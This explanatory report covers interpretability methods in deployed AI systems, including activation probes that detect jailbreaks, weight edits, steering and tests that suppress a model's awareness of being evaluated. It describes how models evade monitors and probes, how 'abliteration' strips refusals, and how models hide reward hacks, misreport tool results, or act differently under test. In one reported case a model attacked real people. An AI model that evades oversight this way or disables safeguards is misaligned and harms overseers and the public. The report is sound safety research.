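The team first had one classifier read each reply together with its prompt, because testers had found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. This halved the rate of serious failures but raised costs by half. The team then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of the traffic. In the final system, a probe replaced the smaller classifier and passed on about 5.5%.

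Training the probe raised a difficulty that doesn't arise with a finished text. The probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving the opening a low score. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position by how harmful the probe judged it to be:

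L = Σ uₜ · ℓₜ, with uₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score at token t and ℓₜ is the usual classification error there. Suppose an exchange has only two positions, with smoothed scores of −3 and 3. Their weights are 0.2% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the first position adds almost nothing to the training loss. If it is harmless, the high score at the second position is a false alarm that gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

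The resulting probe, which reads activations from every layer, almost matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. When the team averaged the two scores, the pair did better than either one alone and better than a pair of ordinary classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. The final system scores each exchange that the probe passes on by weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

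The compute formula accounts for most of the saving. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the smaller one uses about a third of that, and the system without a probe uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of this total because it reads everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute, the total falls to 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth as much. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured. Their headline fortyfold reduction also includes a factor of 5.4 from the earlier switch to two stages, more than half of which came from a newer classifier and faster software.

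It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to break. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on all eight questions). The version without a probe had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about half the time by chance. The red-teaming shows no obvious loss of protection despite much lower costs. The evidence that a probe improves protection comes mainly from the recorded attacks.

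### Two abstracts and a shadow deployment

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has two different abstracts. The one on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, reports a refusal rate of 0.036%, a 5.4-fold saving and 560,000 red-teaming queries. The one in the conference proceedings reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, a fortyfold saving and 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Each set of figures matches a different row of the table. The website abstract describes the two-stage system with ordinary classifiers and mentions probes as something the team had explored, while the proceedings abstract describes the final system, which uses a probe.

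Refusals were slightly more frequent with the probe, at one request in 2,000 (0.05%) instead of one in 2,800, although the two systems protected different Claude models. Anthropic's summary for general readers compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation and calls this an 87% drop. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the first-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

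The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system usually processes real requests and records its decisions without affecting the replies users receive. Anthropic's summary calls the same month simply "deployment". The paper says the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", but only to explain which model's activations the probe reads, and the sentence could equally refer to the red-teaming.

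On this evidence, the final system counts as a demonstration, although it was run on a month of real traffic. If Anthropic has since used the probe to choose which exchanges to stop, the case would count as contributory, like the Gemini case.

### Probes for hacking requests to Claude

A month later, Anthropic announced working probes for a different subject, cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at finding security flaws, and had found more than 500 in publicly available software by its release in February 2026. The same skill could help criminals. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic had developed six cybersecurity probes, which measure the model's activations while it writes its reply.

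Press accounts differ slightly on what happens after a probe flags possible misuse. According to Fortune (2026), the probes flag it in real time, and Anthropic was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) says the new controls "may include" real-time blocking. The safest reading is that the probes were used for detection from the start and that automatic blocking was an option for later. Anthropic also warned that blocking would interfere with some legitimate security research, which reflects the same overlap between attackers and defenders that made the Gemini probes hard to train.

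The model's capabilities, which were evident from its behaviour, prompted the new safeguard. The safeguard used activations to identify users who might abuse the model. This case is also contributory, but unlike the shadow deployment, it involves a safeguard on a released model.

### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from people's messages to its AI agents before processing the messages any further. It needed a detector that was cheap enough to run on every message and missed very little of this information.

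*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by Goodfire and Rakuten staff, describes a detector for personal information in messages. The detector reads the activations of a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of those of the model that answers the user. It runs each message through the sidecar in pieces of up to 128 tokens, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the activations from one of the middle layers into 32,768 features. A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, then uses the features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

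Training on real messages would have meant using the personal data that Rakuten was trying to protect, so Goodfire trained the detector on messages written by a language model. The detector then had to work on real messages, which varied more in length and format and were in both English and Japanese.

Goodfire compared the detector with several alternatives:

- Probes on the sidecar's raw activations, including attention probes, found less of the personal data in real messages. The difference was largest for the simplest probes, which had done well on artificial messages.
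- Llama 3.1 8B, when simply asked to find the personal data, reached an F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the detector that read its features. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the personal data and raises few false alarms.
- Larger language models did about as well as the detector when asked the same question, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.
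- DeBERTa, a much smaller text model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, found as many items as the detector when the boundaries had to be exactly right. It found more when identifying half of an item was enough.

The most striking result is the jump from 51% to 96%, which shows that Llama's activations contained the information needed to find personal data but that prompting did not bring most of it out. Reading Llama's activations was not necessary for this accuracy, though, because DeBERTa, a smaller model used as an ordinary text classifier, did at least as well.

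Goodfire argues that its method is easier to extend. To add a new kind of personal data to a fine-tuned classifier, engineers have to retrain it and check that it still does its old tasks as well, or run a second classifier alongside it. Once a sidecar is running, they can add another probe with almost no overhead and leave the existing ones alone. This is a sensible reason for a company with many privacy rules, though it matters less if the rules seldom change. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this comparison. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes the same kind of tool for catching models that cheat.

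Goodfire acknowledges that earlier studies had mostly found SAE features no better than raw activations for training a classifier, and it found the same in its own tests when all the messages were in English. It suggests that the features helped here because the real messages differed so much from the training data and because Llama 3.1 wasn't designed for Japanese.

Rakuten deployed the detector, and Goodfire presents the test results as the reason, so the case is decisive by the definition used here. The answer to whether a text-only method would have worked is also clearer here than for any other deployed detector. Rakuten could have protected the same data with the fine-tuned DeBERTa instead of an SAE.

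### Is a probe just a cheap classifier?

A sceptic can accept that all these detectors work but deny that understanding the model contributed to them. Engineers train a probe much as they would train a spam filter, without needing to know why the weights work. The history of the Gemini probes supports this. Kramár and colleagues designed probes by hand, but they also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and produced one with a combined error of 2.53%, slightly lower than that of the sliding window. It also independently produced the method of taking the highest score instead of an average.

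Probes and text classifiers differ partly in degree. A fine-tuned DeBERTa also ends in a simple classifier on its own activations, but fine-tuning adjusts the rest of the network to suit the task, while a probe leaves the network unchanged. With Rakuten's sidecar, the activations even come from a different model than the one that talks to the user.

Reading activations still affects what companies can afford, though the sceptic is right about understanding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that the first generation's cost and refusal rate limited its use. If a check adds a quarter to the cost of every request, a company may use it only on its most dangerous models, or not at all. Anthropic estimates that its final system adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, which is low enough to check every request. A text classifier could have made most of the same decisions about individual requests,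 so the probe's benefit is mainly its lower cost.

Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can shape a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The evidence is mixed. On published jailbreaks, the sliding-window probe for Gemini missed 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 8.7%. On the rewritten attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Reading activations seems to help against tricks that leave the request recognisable to the model, but much less when the request has been rewritten to look innocent throughout.

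Knowing which features a probe relies on might help an engineer predict what kinds of rewording would get past it, and check whether it responds to harmful intent or only to the vocabulary of hacking. Goodfire cites this as an advantage of SAE features and says the ones its detector uses are easy to interpret, but it left the supporting results out of its report. Google and Anthropic selected their probes by error rates and cost.

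## Changing a model by editing its weights or internal directions

Engineers can also use what they find inside a model to change the model itself, by rewriting some of its weights, steering its activations while it runs, or using internal directions to guide its training. Researchers have tried all of these many times, but no major developer seems to have published a case where it changed a model in one of these ways and then released it as its ordinary product.

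### Rewriting one fact

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and an engineer wants it to answer "Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where the model keeps such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the software saves every activation. In the second, it adds random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so the model will probably lose the answer. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one saved activation. The effect of that activation is the amount by which "Seattle" recovers:

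effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only its attention part recovered 1.6.

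Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one weight matrix, W, in the feed-forward part of a middle layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that takes a key k, standing for the Space Needle, and returns what the model recalls about it. The software computes k by averaging over about 50 short texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" while still treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. Finally, it changes the weights:

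W′ = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v.

In a toy case that ignores C, k is (1, 0). The old matrix turns k into (2, 1), and the engineer wants (5, 1), so the formula adds 3 to a single weight. An unrelated subject with the key (0, 1) gets the same output as before, but a subject with the key (1, 1) also has 3 added to the first entry of its output. C limits this spillover by moving the change into directions that other subjects' keys rarely use.

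Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The first two columns of results show the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column shows how often, also as a percentage, it still preferred the right answer for a similar subject, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
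| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either changed the model's answers about other subjects or failed on new wordings. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but fifteen volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the kind of fine-tuning that failed on new wordings. Each ROME edit also works in only one direction, so an engineer who changes where the Space Needle is has to make a second edit to change which landmark Seattle is known for. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for training large models.

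### Editing where the fact is not stored

Causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, was a poor predictor of where edits would work best in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts, then used ROME to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have been easier if tracing had found where they were stored. At most other layers, the tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated.

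The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9, and these edits succeeded even though tracing located many facts in other layers.

Tracing may have predicted so little partly because the success of edits barely varied between layers. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found similarly weak predictions with other measures of success, another model and another way of locating facts. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

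Causal tracing helped with ROME's design by pointing to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better on average. But an engineer could have found which of GPT-J's 28 layers to edit by trying them all.

Later researchers kept the editing method but relied less on causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, skips tracing and uses the layer that a software library selects by default. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests MEMIT and two newer methods, AlphaEdit and PMET, and checks their assumptions about where facts are stored by tracing facts in a two-layer toy model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a different kind of network. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) looks for signs of tampering.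 The matrix that ROME adds has an unusually simple structure, which can reveal which layer was edited.

All of these are demonstrations. A company whose model has learned an outdated fact has easier options, such as putting the correct fact in the prompt or letting the model search the web, and it will probably replace the model soon anyway.

Hobbyists have found more use for weight editing than companies have. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that in each of 13 open chat models, refusals depend largely on a single direction, r, in the activations. If r has length 1, replacing each matrix W that writes to the activations with W − rrᵀW prevents the model from writing anything along r, and the model then rarely refuses. People soon published edited versions of popular open models, which they call "abliterated", for download. Looking inside the model was decisive here by this report's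 definition, because the edit removes a direction that somebody found in the activations. The edit also disables a safeguard, which fine-tuning on compliant replies can do too.

### Steering in public

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try a steered model. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they amplified it. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

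Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* stresses that the company neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it on new examples. The steered model was available for 24 hours alongside the ordinary Claude. Anthropic called it a research demonstration, which is the right classification because nobody was trying to improve the product and the ordinary Claude did not change.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could reduce social bias. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on tests of general and medical knowledge. Beyond that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes it could become unusable.

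Turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives to a strength of 5, within the safe range, lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. The effects of other features were hard to predict from their labels. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 4%.

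The researchers had labelled each feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts may not show how the feature affects the output. An engineer who strengthens a feature for one purpose therefore has to test the model for many other changes. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts changed the model's political answers about as precisely as steering did. This gives a company little reason to steer, since prompting doesn't require a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or intervening in the model while it runs.

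Anthropic also offered developers a trial version of its steering tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reports that developers could adjust some of Claude's features, but that the tools were experimental and not meant for production use. There seems to be no public record of a major developer steering a general-release model in 2025 or 2026.

Developers still use steering for research. When Anthropic investigated reckless actions by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that steering with vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for negative emotions, or for rigorous and systematic thinking, made them less likely. Anthropic reports that features for rule-breaking encouraged destructive actions in some contexts, but in others made the model more cautious or led it to refuse. Turning these features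 down might therefore remove something that sometimes prevents the damage. Anthropic describes fixing the problem with new training environments, not a permanent steering vector.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Engineers can also intervene on a model's activations during training, then run the finished model without the intervention. Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to the activations, while concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes such a direction.

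The researchers first look for directions that matter to the fine-tuning task, either with an SAE or by analysing how fine-tuning changes the activations. They inspect the texts that go with each direction and select the ones they don't want the model to use. During fine-tuning, the software removes each selected direction v, of length 1, from every activation h:

h → h − (h · v) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). During training, the model can't use whatever the second entry represented, so it has to learn the task in some other way.

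Casademunt and colleagues tried this on three tasks, including training on the insecure code that makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. With the same data, their method produced about a tenth as many malicious answers as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned the coding task just as well. The method could help when engineers have no examples of situations where a model might go wrong. However, somebody has to recognise the unwanted direction first, and the model might learn the same behaviour through a direction that nobody removed. The case is a demonstration, since the experiments used open models and no developer is publicly known to have trained a product this way.

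### Paying a model for what a probe reads

Goodfire has used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Checking every claim in a long answer requires a capable model with web search, which is too expensive to run millions of times. The researchers suspected that a model's activations often indicate when a claim is doubtful, and that a probe could detect this with little compute.

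They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The researchers used these verdicts to train two probes, one that finds each claim and one that estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. Their score is part of the reward:

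reward = probe score × clarity × relevance

The original Gemma reads the text and scores it for clarity and relevance. These two scores are multiplied by the probe's score, so a correction that scores well on the probe but makes no sense gets a combined score near zero.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and kept the one the probes scored highest. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors before any correction, and 13 came from fixing errors the probes flagged. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which apparently made the rest of the answer more careful.

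The probes are therefore still needed after training, because the new weights alone give only the 10% reduction. The original Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and with corrections inserted as it wrote. Even in the full system, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly.

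Using the probes to choose among 256 responses found successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings of the same responses from 1 to 10. As with Rakuten's detector for personal data, the activations contained information that a prompt didn't bring out. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

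The training had few side effects. The model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests were mostly unchanged, although its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistake it makes would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this. They don't report using the method on a deployed model, so this experiment too is a demonstration.

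### Why laboratories keep detectors out of training

Training on a probe's score is risky if the same probe has to detect misbehaviour later. For example, a deception detector might read only the second entry of an activation. If the model's activation is (1, 3) when it lies, the detector's score is 3. If training penalises high scores, the model could either stop lying or keep lying with an activation of (4, 0), which scores 0. Training rewards both changes equally, but after the second one the detector no longer detects the lies.

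Anthropic's risk report says its rule against using feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview also covers every other monitor that reads activations or written reasoning. Anthropic compares its procedure to splitting data into training, validation and test sets. Monitors and audits serve as the final test, so nobody trains on them. When they reveal a fault, engineers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the monitors and audits.

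Anthropic didn't follow the rule perfectly. Some fine-tuning data came from older models' transcripts, and the filters that selected it had access to those models' reasoning. More seriously, a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, mainly in office work and computer use. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview better at keeping things out of its written reasoning. In one test, Mythos Preview had to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded about 4% of the time when it reasoned at length, whereas earlier models almost never succeeded.

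For its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google measured the effects of training on a model's written reasoning in a small run that was not part of any production model. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

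If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model openly discussed would fall only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Training on the reasoning seems to have mainly taught the model to mention its hacks less often. The direct pressure on the reasoning was probably responsible, because mentions of hacking stayed about the same in a comparable run without access to the reasoning.

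Comparing written reasoning with activations could make a probe seem either less or more reliable than it is. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still carry out the plan, but it may need the activations that a probe reads to do the task, which would make the probe harder to evade. However, people can notice when something is missing from written reasoning, while a model's activations would look no stranger than before if it moved information into a different direction.

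### The reply from people who train on probes

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the risk and try to block the easiest way of evading a probe. During training, their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. The clarity and relevance scores make it harder to earn a reward with strange text that happens to produce the right activations in the frozen copy.

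Their results suggest that this worked. Gemini, which checked claims on the web and didn't use the probes, found fewer false statements after training. The reward probes also chose corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. If training had taught the model to disguise its errors, the probes should have done worse with the trained model's activations. The researchers conclude that, in this case, learning to correct errors was easier than learning to evade the probe, but they say longer training might change that.

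They could draw this conclusion because an outside grader can look up whether a statement about history or biology is false. A laboratory that rewarded a model for appearing honest to a deception probe would often have no such check, so it could not tell whether a falling deception score meant less deception or better hiding. Keeping some probes out of the reward, as Anthropic does with its monitors, is a partial safeguard. Prasad and colleagues did this with the two probes that find and flag false claims. When those probes read the trained model's own activations, about 85% of the claims they flagged were still false.

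## Evidence from inside the model in decisions to release or withhold

A laboratory can still use a detector that it kept out of training to judge the finished model, and might withhold the model if the result is bad enough. The best-known case of a readable finding keeping a neural network out of use comes from medicine and long predates today's language models.

### The pneumonia network that never reached patients

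In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, scored 0.77. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

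The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces rules people can read. One of its rules was that patients with asthma are less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

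The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not find out what else might be wrong. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

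Nobody looked inside the neural network in this case, though it is often, and rightly, described as a success for looking inside a model. The researchers read the rule in a different model trained on the same data and inferred what the neural network had learned. The case therefore doesn't fit any of the four grades. The users' lack of internal evidence about the network counted against it.

The researchers could have confirmed the suspicion with a behavioural test, by giving the network two imaginary patients who differed only in whether they had asthma and comparing the predicted risks. One of the project's datasets had only 46 facts about each patient, so they could have varied each one in turn. That would probably have revealed most of the simple faults, though not all those that depend on a combination of facts. A language model has no fixed list of facts to vary, because its input can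 be any text.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a kind of model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact, plus a few contributions from pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + pair terms

Suppose everything else about a patient gives log-odds of −2.1, a predicted risk of 10.9%. If the model's term for asthma is −0.3, the log-odds fall to −2.4 and the predicted risk to 8.3%. A doctor who can see this term can change it to +0.3, and the predicted risk becomes 14.2%.

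The new model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern again, and had also learned to associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease that the rule-based system had not revealed, which is the kind of hidden fault the researchers had worried about.

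### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Unlike the pneumonia network, language models can recognise a test. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model doesn't always write down its suspicion. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic estimated that this unspoken awareness was present in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

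Such a count doesn't show whether the awareness changed the model's behavior. To find out, Anthropic suppresses the awareness and runs the tests again. Researchers first look for directions in the activations that represent it. They can find these by comparing activations on obvious tests with activations on similar but realistic requests, or by picking out sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to tests and staged situations. They then steer the model's activations away from those directions during a safety test. If the model misbehaves more often than before, its awareness of being tested may have been reducing its misbehavior.

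It may also just be worse at everything, since a strong push in any direction can make a model erratic. The researchers therefore need a control, a push of the same size along directions that have nothing to do with tests. The quantity of interest is

effect of awareness = misbehaviour with awareness suppressed − misbehaviour with control suppressed

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts normally, 5% with the control and 9% with its awareness suppressed. The rate rises by 8 percentage points when awareness is suppressed, but only 4 of those can be due to the loss of awareness, because the control alone raises it by 4. Even that 4-point difference could be chance, since its standard error is about 3.6 points with 100 transcripts in each condition. The researchers would need more than 300 in each to distinguish it clearly from chance.

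Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the first of its models to have interpretability tests in its system card. Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested in honeypots (situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved) and in longer conversations in which an automated auditor probes the model. In some scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often. Its good record seems to have depended partly on recognising the tests, although Anthropic still judged it substantially safer than earlier Claude models.

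For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the automated audits and the scenarios in which a model acting on its own might sabotage or blackmail somebody, and added tests of deception and flattery. It also suppressed the model's awareness of being tested during a set of biology questions, where a model that suspects a test might have a reason to hide what it knows. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also searched training transcripts for signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work.

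### Why the results are hard to read

If pushing along the awareness direction does more damage than pushing along a random one, that might only mean that the model relies heavily on the awareness direction. A model may make little use of a random direction, so pushing along it does almost nothing. A fairer control would be a direction that the model uses constantly for an unrelated purpose, such as representing who is speaking, because pushing along it would do more damage.

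Feature labels can also mislead. A feature that responds to staged situations may also respond to anything suspicious, including a forged invoice or a request from someone pretending to be the boss. Suppressing it might stop the model from noticing that it is being tested, or from noticing that a request is dishonest. Either would increase misbehaviour, but in the second case the increase would not show how the model treats people outside tests. When Anthropic steered an older model to reduce social bias, it found that a feature's label is an unreliable guide to what turning the feature up or down will do.

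A null result isn't conclusive either. If behaviour stays the same after suppression, it may not depend on whether the model detects a test, or the researchers may have missed other directions that represent being tested.

Critics have also asked for more of these tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness differently. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

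These figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. cheema credits Anthropic with trying to measure evaluation awareness and admitting that it reduces confidence in the model's safety, but objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction. The card reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, but not whether the choice would otherwise have been worse.

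Some simple arithmetic shows why the missing estimate matters. Let p be the share of transcripts in which the model's awareness affects its behaviour. If it misbehaves at rate a in those transcripts and at rate u in the rest, the rate that testers observe is

m = p · a + (1 − p) · u

In the most worrying case, the model never misbehaves when awareness affects its behaviour, so a is 0 and u = m/(1 − p). Suppose testers see misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. The rate without awareness would be 1.4% if p is 29% and 1.8% if p is 43%. Neither would change many decisions. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If awareness had affected all of those runs, an observed rate of 1% could mean a rate of 25% without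 awareness.

The 96% figure is too high for p, because a model can consider a possibility and dismiss it, or accept it and carry on as before. The lower figures may be too reassuring, since the most tempting scenarios are also likely to be the most obviously artificial. In that case, the formula compares two different kinds of situation, and the model might misbehave far more in a real situation that is equally tempting.

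The most worrying case also depends on a model behaving better when it is aware of being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

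In this case, the model's belief that it was being tested may have made its behaviour worse. If so, a would be higher than u, and correcting for awareness would make the model look safer than its raw score does. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against putting much weight on that. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because the model reasoned this way and was wrong.

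### A suspected lie about a calculation

One finding from inside Opus 4.6 was in the model's favour. When the rigged calculation tool returned 492, the model reported 491. The attribution graph suggested that the model's own answer had displaced the tool's, and that the model was not deliberately lying.

The difference could matter to a company about to release a model. If the model knowingly misreports its tools' results, users can't trust what it says about its own work, and the fault might extend to other kinds of dishonesty. If it instead gives too much weight to its own arithmetic, the problem is narrower, and engineers could try to fix it with training examples in which the tool and the model disagree. The graph doesn't completely rule out deception, because the deception features became active after the model wrote the wrong number, and by then it may have represented the report as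 untrue.

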